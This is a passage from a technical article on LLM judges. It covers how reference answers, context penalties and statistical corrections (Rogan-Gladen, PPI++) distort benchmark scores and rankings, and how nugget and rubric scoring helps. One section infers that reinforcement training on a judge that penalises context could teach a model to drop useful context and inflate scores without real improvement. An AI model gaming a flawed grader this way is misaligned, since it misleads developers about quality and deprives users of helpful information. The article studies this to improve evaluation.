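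Whether the judge has a reference answer can matter even more. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgements. These results concern wrong answers, which can be short or long, so they are not evidence that judges reward length.

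A reference can also make a judge too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge that compared 624 answers with references wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5. Most of the wrong rejections occurred where the references were incomplete. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it gives one of many. A judge may thus be too generous to wrong answers when it has no reference and too harsh on detailed answers when its reference is short, even if length itself affects its scores the same way in both cases.

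### The added-content test

A developer can find out how a particular judge treats useful context by adding it to answers that people already accept. The test needs no special software, and it compares useful context with other text of the same length:

1. Choose about 50 accepted answers from the response types the judge will grade. Include some that score below the maximum, so that there is room for scores to rise.
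2. Write three longer versions of each answer, with the additions in the same place and of about the same length. One version adds useful context, one adds padding and one adds off-topic text. A second person checks that the useful context is true and that the padding contains no new information.
3. Have people score the original and the longer versions without knowing the judge's scores or the purpose of the additions. Give different versions of the same answer to different raters, because seeing them together would draw attention to the added text.
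4. Run the judge on every version separately, with the same rubric, reference and settings as in normal use.
5. Calculate how far each addition moves the judge's score and the human score, then subtract the human shift from the judge's.

For the chicken question, the original could be "74 °C (165 °F)". The useful version adds where to put the probe, the padded version repeats the temperature in other words, and the off-topic version adds a sentence about poultry farming. In symbols, with J and H for the judge's and people's average scores:

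excess shift = (J longer − J original) − (H longer − H original)

This is also the change in signed error between the original and the longer version. A judge that is equally strict with every answer has an excess shift of zero, so general strictness does not look like a penalty on context. An invented set of results might look like this:

| Added text | Human shift | Judge shift | Excess shift |
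|---|---|---|---|
| Useful context | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Padding | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Off-topic text | −1.0 | −0.9 | +0.1 |

The judge takes 0.6 points off for both useful context and padding, while people reward the context and mark down the padding. In a test with only padding, this judge's score changes would have almost matched people's. A judge with verbosity bias would instead show a positive excess shift for padding, and perhaps for off-topic text too. If the excess shifts for individual answers have a standard deviation of one point, the 95% margin of error with 50 answers is about 0.28, so −0.9 is clearly different from zero and −0.1 is not. For pass-or-fail grading, the developer can compare how often each addition turns a pass into a fail for the judge and for people.

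Measuring the human shift is essential because the person who wrote an addition may be wrong about its value. Earlier studies have done parts of this test. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students compared 250 answers edited for verbosity with the originals, using a five-point scale on which 3 meant equivalent. Soumik also compared judges with people, though only on formatting. Two people preferred the version with headings and bullet points 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73–97% of the time. A third person chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. Soumik excluded these careless answers, which were split almost evenly between the two formats because he had randomised the order.

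Raters' instructions should match what the judge is supposed to measure. *Judging the Judges* (2024), a separate paper from Soumik's, told human graders to accept correct extra information and harmless verbosity because they were grading only whether the answer was right. Under that standard, neither useful context nor padding should change the verdict, and a judge that rejects a correct answer for either is making a false rejection. If the judge is supposed to measure overall helpfulness, people may reasonably score a padded answer lower, and the judge should too.

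## What the errors do to averages and rankings, and how far statistics can correct them

Most readers of a benchmark see only each model's average score and its place in the ranking. A judge that marks good answers as failures lowers the average. If it rejects more of one model's good answers than another's, it can also rank the worse model first. Several statistical methods use a sample of human labels to estimate the average score people would have given, but the estimates can be badly wrong if the answers to label are poorly chosen.

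### When a judge overstates and when it understates

Let θ again be the share of a model's answers that people would accept, q1 the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The share that the judge will pass on average, p, is then

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Subtracting θ gives the bias:

p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − q0) − θ(1 − q1)

The first term is the share of all answers that the judge wrongly passes, and the second is the share it wrongly fails. They cancel when

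θ = (1 − q0) / [(1 − q0) + (1 − q1)]

Lee and colleagues show that the judge scores models too high when their true acceptance rate is below a certain point, and too low when it is above that point. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the point is 75%. A model that people accept 50% of the time would score 60%, and one they accept 95% of the time would score 87%.

A strict judge starts to understate models at a much lower acceptance rate. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%, so it would understate any model whose outputs people accept more than about 17% of the time.

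If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, the gap between their expected scores is

p_B − p_A = (q0 + q1 − 1)(θ_B − θ_A)

The quantity q0 + q1 − 1 is Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. From here on, J means this measure, not a judge's score. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers at the same rate. A judge with a J of 0.85 shrinks a true 5-point gap between two models to 4.25 points. So a judge that is equally strict with every model makes the gaps look smaller, but still ranks the models correctly given enough answers.

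### How a penalty on context reverses a ranking

A penalty on useful extra context lowers some models' scores more than others', because some models add more context. Suppose people would accept 80% of model A's answers and 85% of model B's, and the judge's specificity is 0.90. Its sensitivity is 0.95 on terse answers and 0.80 on answers with extra context. Extra context appears in 10% of A's answers and 70% of B's, at the same rate in good and bad answers.

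The judge's sensitivity for each model is an average over its two kinds of answer:

A: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.935

B: 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.845

The expected scores follow:

A: 0.80 × 0.935 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 76.8%

B: 0.85 × 0.845 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 73.3%

The judge scores A 3.2 points too low and B 11.7 points too low, so B appears to trail by 3.5 points when it actually leads by 5. With these numbers, the ranking reverses once more than about 43% of B's answers include extra context.

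Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule that the error in a comparison is the difference between the signed errors of the two results being compared. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to it. Crayton tested an automatic scorer that checked whether models made unsupported claims about nonexistent cities, films and scientists. The scorer combined fixed rules with an LLM for unclear cases. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, it had an F1 of 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts. With 48 responses per prompt, chance could explain that spread.

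A larger test on 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence. When measured by the scorer, a follow-up prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. The increase was 2.3 points under the reference labels, too small to distinguish from zero. Those labels came from another LLM, so the study shows how unequal errors distort a comparison but not how far the scorer was from human opinion.

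### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the formula for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction that Lee and colleagues use, as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The result depends on whose answers are in the calibration set. If the developer pools the labels from both models, the sensitivity is about 0.89 and J is about 0.79. The corrected scores are (0.768 − 0.10) / 0.79 = 84.6% for A and (0.733 − 0.10) / 0.79 = 80.2% for B. The average is about right, but the ranking is still wrong, and the false gap has grown from 3.5 points to 4.4.

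Better estimates of the pooled sensitivity would not help. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when two models share one calibration, the corrected gap between them is the raw gap divided by J. J is positive for any useful judge, so a shared correction can enlarge the gap but not reverse it.

Developers may want to share calibration between models if they already have labels for a model in use and want to compare a new one with it without labelling more answers. If they have labelled only A's answers, the correction gives 80.0% for A and 75.8% for B, so B, the new model, looks even worse than in the raw scores.

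| Correction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the judge's score) | 76.8% | 73.3% |
| One sensitivity from both models' labels | 84.6% | 80.2% |
| A's sensitivity used for both | 80.0% | 75.8% |
| Each model's own sensitivity | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| Separate sensitivity for each response type | 80.0% | 85.0% |

The last row follows a suggestion by Lee and colleagues to estimate the judge's errors separately for groups such as short and long responses. In the example, the sensitivities of 0.95 and 0.80 apply to both models, so the developer can pool the two models' labels within each type, correct the pass rate for each type, and combine the results according to how often each model produces that type. This makes better use of the labels, but someone has to tag every judged answer by type, and the method works only if the tags account for the whole difference between the models, which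 length alone may not do.

#### The margin of error

The corrected score is uncertain because the developer has estimated three quantities: the pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Suppose the judge has graded n answers, and the calibration set has m1 answers that people accepted and m0 that they rejected. The standard error is approximately

(1 / J) × √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ]

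The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues make small adjustments to each estimate so that the interval is more reliable when there are few labels, and they provide Python code for the calculation.

Suppose the judge grades 10,000 of B's answers and people label 200 others chosen at random, accepting 170 and rejecting 30. The corrected score is 85%, plus or minus 6.7 points. The usual calculation, which doesn't account for the judge's errors, would give 73.3%, plus or minus 0.9 points, which is far from the true value.

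Very small groups can make the correction useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

### A comparison that shared calibration made worse

Fiedler first tested shared calibration in simulations where the true gap between two models was 5 points. When the judge's J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction estimated the gap less accurately than the raw scores did, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap less often.

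Fiedler then used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, to compare the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The answer key supplied the true labels, so human disagreement did not affect the results. Fiedler calibrated the shared correction on Qwen's answers alone.

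On biology questions, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The estimates of its lead were very different:

| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated per model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
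| PPI++, calibrated per model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The gap in raw scores already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction made it about 2.6 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.9 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. The corrected intervals also excluded the true gap. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma 3's, mainly because it recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers and 75% of Gemma 3's. The study does not explain this difference or link it to extra context. Calibrating Rogan-Gladen separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++, an alternative explained below, got the direction of the gap right but overstated the lead.

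Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J with its interval, before sharing any calibration between models. If the interval excludes zero, the developer should not share the calibration. But an interval that includes zero does not guarantee that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals included zero and the two models were almost tied. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both of those intervals excluded a tie.

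In the A and B example, this check can easily miss the penalty on context. The judge's J is 0.835 for A and 0.745 for B, a difference of 0.09. With 200 random labels per model, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.16, so the interval would usually include zero. Splitting the same 400 labels by response type would usually reveal the problem, because the judge's sensitivity is 15 points lower on answers with extra context, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

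### Prediction-powered inference

Rogan-Gladen starts from the judge's score and tries to undo its errors. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. People label a random sample of the model's answers, and the judge grades both the sample and a much larger set. In a form that covers PPI and its refinement PPI++, the estimate is

θ = H + λ × (judge's pass rate on the large set − judge's pass rate on the sample)

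H is the share of the sample that people accept, and λ (lambda) controls how much the judge's scores count. The original PPI sets λ to 1. PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the smallest margin of error, and that λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's.

Suppose people accept 87% of a sample of B's answers. The judge passes 75% of the sample but 73.3% of the large set, which suggests that the sample's answers happened to be slightly better than usual. PPI lowers the 87% estimate by the full 1.7-point difference, to 85.3%. PPI++ multiplies the difference by λ, which is about 0.48 for B, and so lowers the estimate only to 86.2%.

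The judge's penalty on context does not bias this estimate, because it lowers both pass rates by the same amount on average and so cancels in the subtraction. The developer does not need to estimate sensitivity or specificity. PPI also works for scores on a scale such as 1 to 5, where setting λ to 1 means subtracting the average signed error in the sample from the judge's average.

PPI++ also works better than Rogan-Gladen when the judge is weak. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate relies increasingly on the human labels. Rogan-Gladen divides by J, so a J close to zero magnifies every small error in the other estimates.

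*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. It also proves that, for pass-or-fail labels, no standard method beats a well-tuned PPI++. Both results assume that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being evaluated.

They then tested the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the choices as labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27–30 points wide with PPI++, 35–44 with PPI and 76–96 with Rogan-Gladen, which covers most of the possible range. The 41–49 human labels alone would have given intervals of about 24–26 points by the ordinary formula. The judges had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46, so they added little or nothing to the labels.

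The judge in the A and B example is much better. The table shows approximate 95% margins with 200 random labels and 10,000 judged answers for each model:

| Method | Model A | Model B | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±5.5 points | ±4.9 points | ±7.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated per model | ±4.4 points | ±6.7 points | ±8.0 points |
| PPI++, calibrated per model | ±3.4 points | ±4.0 points | ±5.3 points |

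PPI++ is the most precise method for both models. Rogan-Gladen is more precise than human labels alone for A but not for B, because the judge makes more mistakes on B's answers. None of the methods is precise enough to establish that B is 5 points better. Using the same questions for both models may narrow the intervals in the last column, since some questions are hard for both.

### How many labels a correction needs

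Lee and colleagues report that about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide in one setting, where the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and passes 30% of a very large test set. That figure is too optimistic for most purposes. With those error rates, the judge would pass 30% of the answers even if all of them were bad, so the corrected score is zero and the formula cuts off the half of the interval that falls below zero. Even then, their published code gives a width of about 13 points with labels for 100 good and 100 bad answers, and it takes about 180 of each to reach 10 points. If the same judge passed 70% of the answers, the developer would need about 540 labels for that width.

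The mix of labels matters as well as the number. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten good and ten bad answers, then using the judge's error rates on them to decide how many more of each to collect. The most efficient ratio is roughly

m0 / m1 = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)]

For model B, this gives about 45 bad answers and 155 good ones in a set of 200. Good answers get more of the labels because B has many of them and the judge often misjudges them.

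With too few human labels, correcting a judge's scores can make a ranking less accurate. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human choices for calibration, and repeated this with 100 random splits. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the raw scores never gave the correct ranking, while the corrected scores did in 37% of the splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores gave the correct ranking in 86% of the splits and the corrected scores in only 46%, because the judge's bias had rarely changed the order and the correction mostly added noise. When they used 40% of the choices for calibration, the corrected scores gave the correct ranking in 75% of the splits and the raw scores in 61%.

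Sometimes a developer would do better to ignore the judge and use only human labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise result than a purely human evaluation using the same labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval. Rogan-Gladen was the only correction they compared with human labels, and PPI++ would do better in the same test.

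A developer who only wants to know whether a judge distorts a comparison can have people label both models' answers to the same questions. Crayton did this with an LLM in place of people and found it much more informative than a correction. For one pair of prompts, the scorer's ratings differed by 11.3 points and the direct labels by 7.0. The Rogan-Gladen correction, calibrated on 48 responses per prompt, gave a difference of 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

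### Which correction survives a change in the data

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan-Gladen because it remains accurate when the test data differ from the calibration data. Fiedler considers a different kind of change between the two datasets and finds that PPI++ is more reliable and that Rogan-Gladen fails under that change.

Lee and colleagues allow the share of good answers to differ between the calibration and test sets while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This could happen if a developer deliberately collected many bad answers for calibration. Suppose people accept 75% of the calibration answers but only 50% of the test answers, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Rogan-Gladen still returns 50%. PPI returns 60%, because it assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both sets, but that error depends on the share of good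 answers.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) confirmed this in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, even though it counted against their own method, which converts each judge score into an estimate of the human score. On 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, their method was far more precise than Rogan-Gladen when the calibration and test data matched. When they changed the share of positive labels in the calibration set from about 50% to 30% or 70%, their method's estimates were off by 14 points, while Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 1 point.

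Fiedler lets the judge's error rates vary from one model to another. Rogan-Gladen then fails if the models share a calibration, while PPI++ succeeds because it uses new labels for each model. PPI++'s advantage comes partly from those extra labels, not just from its formula. Fiedler shows that if PPI++ has to reuse another model's labels, it could be accurate only with λ = 1/J, which turns it into Rogan-Gladen.

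A penalty on extra context causes the kind of change that Fiedler studied. Model B writes more context, so the judge makes more mistakes on its answers, and we cannot estimate how many from model A's labels. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may fail if response length or style affects the judge differently in the two datasets. PPI++ with labels from each model is therefore safer for comparing models. Rogan-Gladen is useful when the developer has reason to believe that the judge's errors are stable within each response type but the share of good answers has changed.

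Neither method corrects for a calibration set with the wrong mix of answers. Suppose people label only B's answers, but half of the labelled answers are terse instead of 30%. Rogan-Gladen then gives 81.7% and PPI 82.5%, when the true figure is 85%. The developer can fix this by weighting each response type by how common it is. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops PPI for similar cases, such as a social media company that labels comments only from selected accounts.

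Researchers sometimes have to assume that a judge's error rates also hold for kinds of data missing from the calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar pairs among 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviewers, then applied the Rogan-Gladen correction. The calibration set had no pairs from two human reviewers, and the paper calls the assumption that the error rates also apply to them "plausible but untested". Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing such assumptions with 50 to 200 labeled responses from each new model. In their main experiment, a calibration based on one model worked for three others but overestimated a deliberately unhelpful one by 31 points out of 100. Including response length in the calibration raised the share of model pairs ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%. GPT-5 supplied the "true" scores in that experiment,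 so the results may not hold for human labels.

### Individual verdicts stay wrong

A correction can recover B's 85%, but it doesn't identify which answers the judge got wrong. Out of 1,000 of B's answers, the judge fails about 267. People would accept 132 of those, and 119 of the 132 have extra context. A developer who reads these failed answers to find out what to fix would spend about half the time on answers that need no fixing, and might conclude that the model should add less context.

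The correction also doesn't help when software acts on each verdict separately, for example by blocking a failed answer or sending it back for a rewrite. The developer then needs a judge that makes fewer mistakes.

### Choosing prompts and training models with the raw score

The two models in the example could also be one model with two prompts, one asking for brief answers and the other allowing useful context. A developer who picks the prompt with the higher raw score will choose the brief one, and the share of answers people accept will be 5 percentage points lower than with the other prompt.

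Because of the penalty, a prompt that adds context also has to produce better answers to get the same score. If people accept 80% of the terse answers, the judge passes 78% of the terse answers. If every answer included context, people would have to accept 97% of them for the judge to pass 78%.

Landesberg and Narayan describe the same kind of mistake with the opposite bias. A judge favours elaborate answers, so the developer releases the version with the higher score, and users dislike it. They present this as a common failure, not as a result they measured.

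Errors could have a larger effect when a model is trained on the judge's verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that earned high rewards. Research on faulty rewards has mostly considered random errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, shows that such errors multiply the training signal by Youden's J, which weakens the signal but leaves it favouring correct answers.

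Experiments support this for random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), researchers trained models using unit-test results, some of which they had flipped at random. The best average score was 0.892 when they flipped the results for 5% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, and 0.896 when they flipped 50% and 5%. Rejecting half of the correct answers at random did no visible harm, although each figure comes from a single training run.

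A penalty on context is different because the model can learn to avoid it. In the example, a good terse answer has a 95% chance of a reward and a good answer with context has an 80% chance. If the judge doesn't mark an answer down for leaving out the context, training should push the model to leave it out, even when people find it useful. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) mentions a similar source of error in programming, where automatic tests may reject some correct solutions. None of these studies trained a model with a judge that penalises useful extra context, so the effect on training is inferred from the arithmetic, and its size is unknown.

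If it does happen, it won't be visible in the judge's scores. Suppose training reduces the share of B's answers with extra context from 70% to 10%, and people still accept 85% of B's answers overall. The raw score rises from 73.3% to 81.0% without any improvement. If the developer corrects the new score with the old calibration, it becomes 95.3%, which looks like a gain of 10 points. The developer would need human labels for the new version's answers to see that nothing had improved.

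## Scoring essential and optional content separately

Statistical corrections don't change the judge's individual verdicts. A developer can improve those verdicts by deciding before grading starts whether extra content is necessary, instead of asking the judge. In nugget evaluation, a person or an LLM lists the facts an answer could contain (the nuggets) and marks each one "vital" or "okay". A good answer must include the vital facts, while okay facts are worth including but optional. The grader then only has to check which facts the answer contains. For the chicken question, the temperature would be vital, and the advice to measure at the thickest part and keep the probe off the bone would be two okay facts.

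The method comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs TREC. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a pilot with 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?", for which an answer can be partly right in many ways. A trained assessor read eight systems' answers to a question, listed the facts, marked the vital ones and recorded which facts each answer contained. For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the vital facts were his acting career, his accident and his treatment. Three other facts, including that he had written an autobiography, were optional. NIST adopted the method for TREC's question-answering track the same year.

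### The length allowance

The 2003 rule combines two scores. Recall is the share of the vital facts that the answer contains. Recall alone would not work, because a system could get a perfect score by returning every document it had. The usual second score is precision, here the share of an answer's facts that are on the list. But in a trial, assessors found it unworkable to count all the facts in an answer, so Voorhees used length as a rough substitute. Each listed fact in the answer, vital or okay, earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. Precision is 1 if the answer is no longer than its total allowance. Otherwise,

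precision = 1 − (length − allowance) / length

The final score is a weighted F:

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A higher β (beta) gives recall more weight. The pilot used 5, a value that Voorhees calls arbitrary.

The chicken answer contains one vital fact and two okay ones, so its allowance is 300 characters. The answer is only 60 characters long, so recall, precision and F are all 1. An answer with only the temperature also scores 1. In contrast, Ragas' formula lowers the score for every true statement that the reference lacks.

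Longer answers show the effect of the allowance better. Suppose the list has four vital facts, and an answer states three of them in 390 characters. Recall is 0.75 and precision is 300/390, or 0.77. Adding two okay facts in another 260 characters raises the allowance to 500 and the length to 650, so precision is still 0.77. Precision would fall to 300/650, or 0.46, if okay facts earned no allowance or if the extra 260 characters were padding.

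| Answer | Characters | Recall | Precision | F (β = 5) | F (β = 3) | F (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 vital facts | 390 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 3 vital and 2 okay facts | 650 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 3 vital facts and padding | 650 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 4 vital facts and much more padding | 1,300 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

With a weight of 5, the padding in the third answer lowers its score by only 0.02 points, and the last answer easily wins because it has every vital fact. With a weight of 1, the last answer scores lowest. The pilot's rankings changed similarly. The system with the longest answers, averaging 1,237 characters, ranked sixth of eight with a weight of 5 and last with lower weights, while one that averaged 165 characters rose from fourth to first. NIST used a weight of 3 the next year, according to Voorhees's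 *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*.

Voorhees intended okay facts to have no effect on the score, but this is only approximately true. In the 390-character answer, an okay fact stated in 60 characters would raise precision to 0.89, because the unused part of its allowance offsets wordiness elsewhere. An okay fact stated in 200 characters would lower it to 0.68. Short answers can also contain padding without being penalized. For example, the chicken answer could repeat itself for another 240 characters and keep the same score.

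### The automated version

Assessors had to compare every answer with every fact, which made the method expensive. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe AutoNuggetizer, software that gives this work to an LLM. They built it for the 2024 TREC track on systems that look up documents before answering, where answers could have up to 400 words. GPT-4o performs each step:

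1. **Writing the facts.** GPT-4o goes through documents relevant to the question and repeatedly updates a list of up to 30 facts, each 1 to 12 words long.
2. **Labelling them.** A second prompt asks GPT-4o to mark each fact vital or okay, using definitions close to those from 2003. The software keeps the 20 most important facts.
3. **Matching.** GPT-4o receives the question, an answer and up to ten facts at a time. It decides whether the answer supports each fact fully, partially or not at all. The wording doesn't have to match.

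The main result is the strict vital score:

strict vital score = vital facts fully supported / all vital facts

One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) includes GPT-4o's list of nine vital facts and six okay ones for this question. The later paper shows how GPT-4o checked one answer against four of the vital facts. GPT-4o judged that the answer fully supported two, partially supported one and did not support the other, so the answer's strict score on those four is 0.5.

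The strict vital score drops the length allowance and excludes okay facts. It therefore penalizes neither useful extra context nor padding, as long as the answer stays within 400 words.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version. Four LLMs each write a list of facts, and GPT-4.1 merges the lists and does the matching. The questions are longer, so the track also reports how many parts of a question the answer covers. A part counts as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of the facts assigned to it.

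### Agreement with NIST assessors

Both years' studies measure agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), which is the share of system pairs that people and the LLM rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means there is no relationship between them.

In 2024, assessors graded 45 sets of answers. On 36 questions, they edited GPT-4o's draft facts and matched them to the answers themselves. The τ between their scores and the fully automatic strict vital scores was 0.887, meaning about 94% of pairs of sets were in the same order. On another 20 questions, assessors also wrote the facts from scratch, and τ fell to 0.727, or about 86% of pairs. Part of the drop is probably due to the smaller number of questions, since τ was 0.826 on a subset of 20 questions with edited facts.

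Agreement on single questions was much lower. On the 36 questions with edited facts, τ averaged 0.490, so GPT-4o and the assessors ordered only about three pairs in four the same way. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the automatic scores are inadequate for fine-grained debugging of individual answers. The average rose to 0.662 when GPT-4o matched answers to the assessors' edited facts instead of its own. Some improvement was likely because both scores then used the same list. The remaining disagreement comes from the matching, which is still far from solved.

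The published 2025 scores of 20 systems on 22 questions allow a similar comparison. When GPT-4.1 matched answers to facts that assessors had edited, τ with the assessors' matching works out at about 0.84. It is about 0.78 when LLMs also wrote the facts, from documents that people had judged relevant. Upadhyay and colleagues also plot the results for individual questions and find the most scatter when LLMs do everything, including judging which documents are relevant.

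The LLM judges were stricter than the assessors in 2024 but more lenient in 2025, which these correlations don't show. In 2024, GPT-4o found full support for 27.2% of the edited facts, while assessors found it for 35.6%. GPT-4o chose "partial support" nearly three times as often as they did, and the strict score counts that as zero. In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave all 20 systems higher strict vital scores than the assessors did, by about 0.09 on average. It gave the assessors' top system 0.48, while they gave it 0.39. The two years used different LLMs and different kinds of question, so the reason for the change is unclear. Raising the 2025 scores to correct for the strictness seen in 2024 would have made them less accurate.

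### Must-have statements in medicine

A medical benchmark uses optional facts in another way. Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024), in *K-QA*, had physicians answer 201 real patients' questions, divide the answers into 1,589 statements and mark 892 as "must have" and 697 as "nice to have". The benchmark has two measures:

comprehensiveness = must-have statements that the answer conveys / all must-have statements

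hallucination rate = number of statements of either kind that the answer contradicts

A model is penalised for contradicting a nice-to-have statement but not for omitting one. These statements let the judge check optional claims that a short reference answer would not cover. The check is limited to claims on the physicians' list, so a made-up side effect that no statement mentions changes neither measure.

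Neither measure includes length, but longer answers did not always score higher. Google's BARD averaged 242 words per answer, nearly three times as many as the physicians, and conveyed 62.5% of the must-have statements. GPT-4 with three worked examples in its prompt averaged 133 words and conveyed 67.7%.

To test the matching, three physicians and GPT-4 classified 402 statements as conveyed, contradicted or neither. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 83.0% of the time, and pairs of physicians agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. As with averaged scores, comparing GPT-4 with the majority makes it look slightly better than it was.

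### Rubrics with essential, optional and pitfall items

Some rubrics give optional content a small positive weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a method for training models with rubric scores, has an LLM write 7 to 20 items for each question. The method gives essential items a weight of 5, important ones 3 or 4, and optional ones 1 or 2. "Pitfall" items describe common mistakes or omissions and have weights of −1 or −2.

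Suppose the chicken rubric has the temperature as an essential item with a weight of 5 and the two probe tips as optional items with a weight of 1 each. If the score is the weight earned divided by the total, the full answer scores 1 and the temperature alone scores 5/7, or 0.71. If the tips were treated as okay facts instead, both answers would score 1. Optional items should add points if the people whose scores the judge should match give the full answer a higher score. If they consider both answers equally good, okay facts fit better.

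With equal weights, optional items can outweigh essential ones. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which an answer that names the wrong capital of France beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. If the chicken rubric used equal weights, an answer with only the correct temperature would score 0.33, and one with a wrong temperature and both probe tips would score 0.67. Weights of 5, 1 and 1 reduce the dangerous answer's score to 2/7, or 0.29.

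*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) turns this into a test. A panel of experts decides which criteria are essential, and the developer calculates the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one of them. For the weighted chicken rubric, that share is 29%, which is still high for an answer that could make someone ill. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives a score of zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Additional criteria count only for answers that pass this check.

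Negative items need more care. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, weights its criteria from −3 to +3, with +1 for a "nice-to-have" detail and −1 for a minor fault such as an unhelpful tangent. If a criterion deducts a point for tangents in general, the judge has to decide whether the probe advice is one. It is safer for the rubric writer to name the tangent, for example "discusses the history of poultry farming".

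### Deciding which facts are vital

Someone still has to judge what is necessary with these methods, but they do it when writing the list instead of when grading. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), GPT-4o and a medical student separately sorted 293 statements into must-have and nice-to-have. They agreed on 80.9%, with a kappa of 0.554.

GPT-4o also marked a larger share of facts vital than NIST's assessors did in 2024. On the 36 questions with edited facts, it marked 66% of its own facts vital, and assessors marked 61% of theirs. On the 20 questions where assessors wrote the facts themselves, the figures were 70% and 59%. In the slave-trade example, GPT-4o marked the rulers' alliances with Europeans as okay, while the assessors marked a similar fact vital in their edited list. An answer that left out the alliances would lose marks only under the assessors'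 list.

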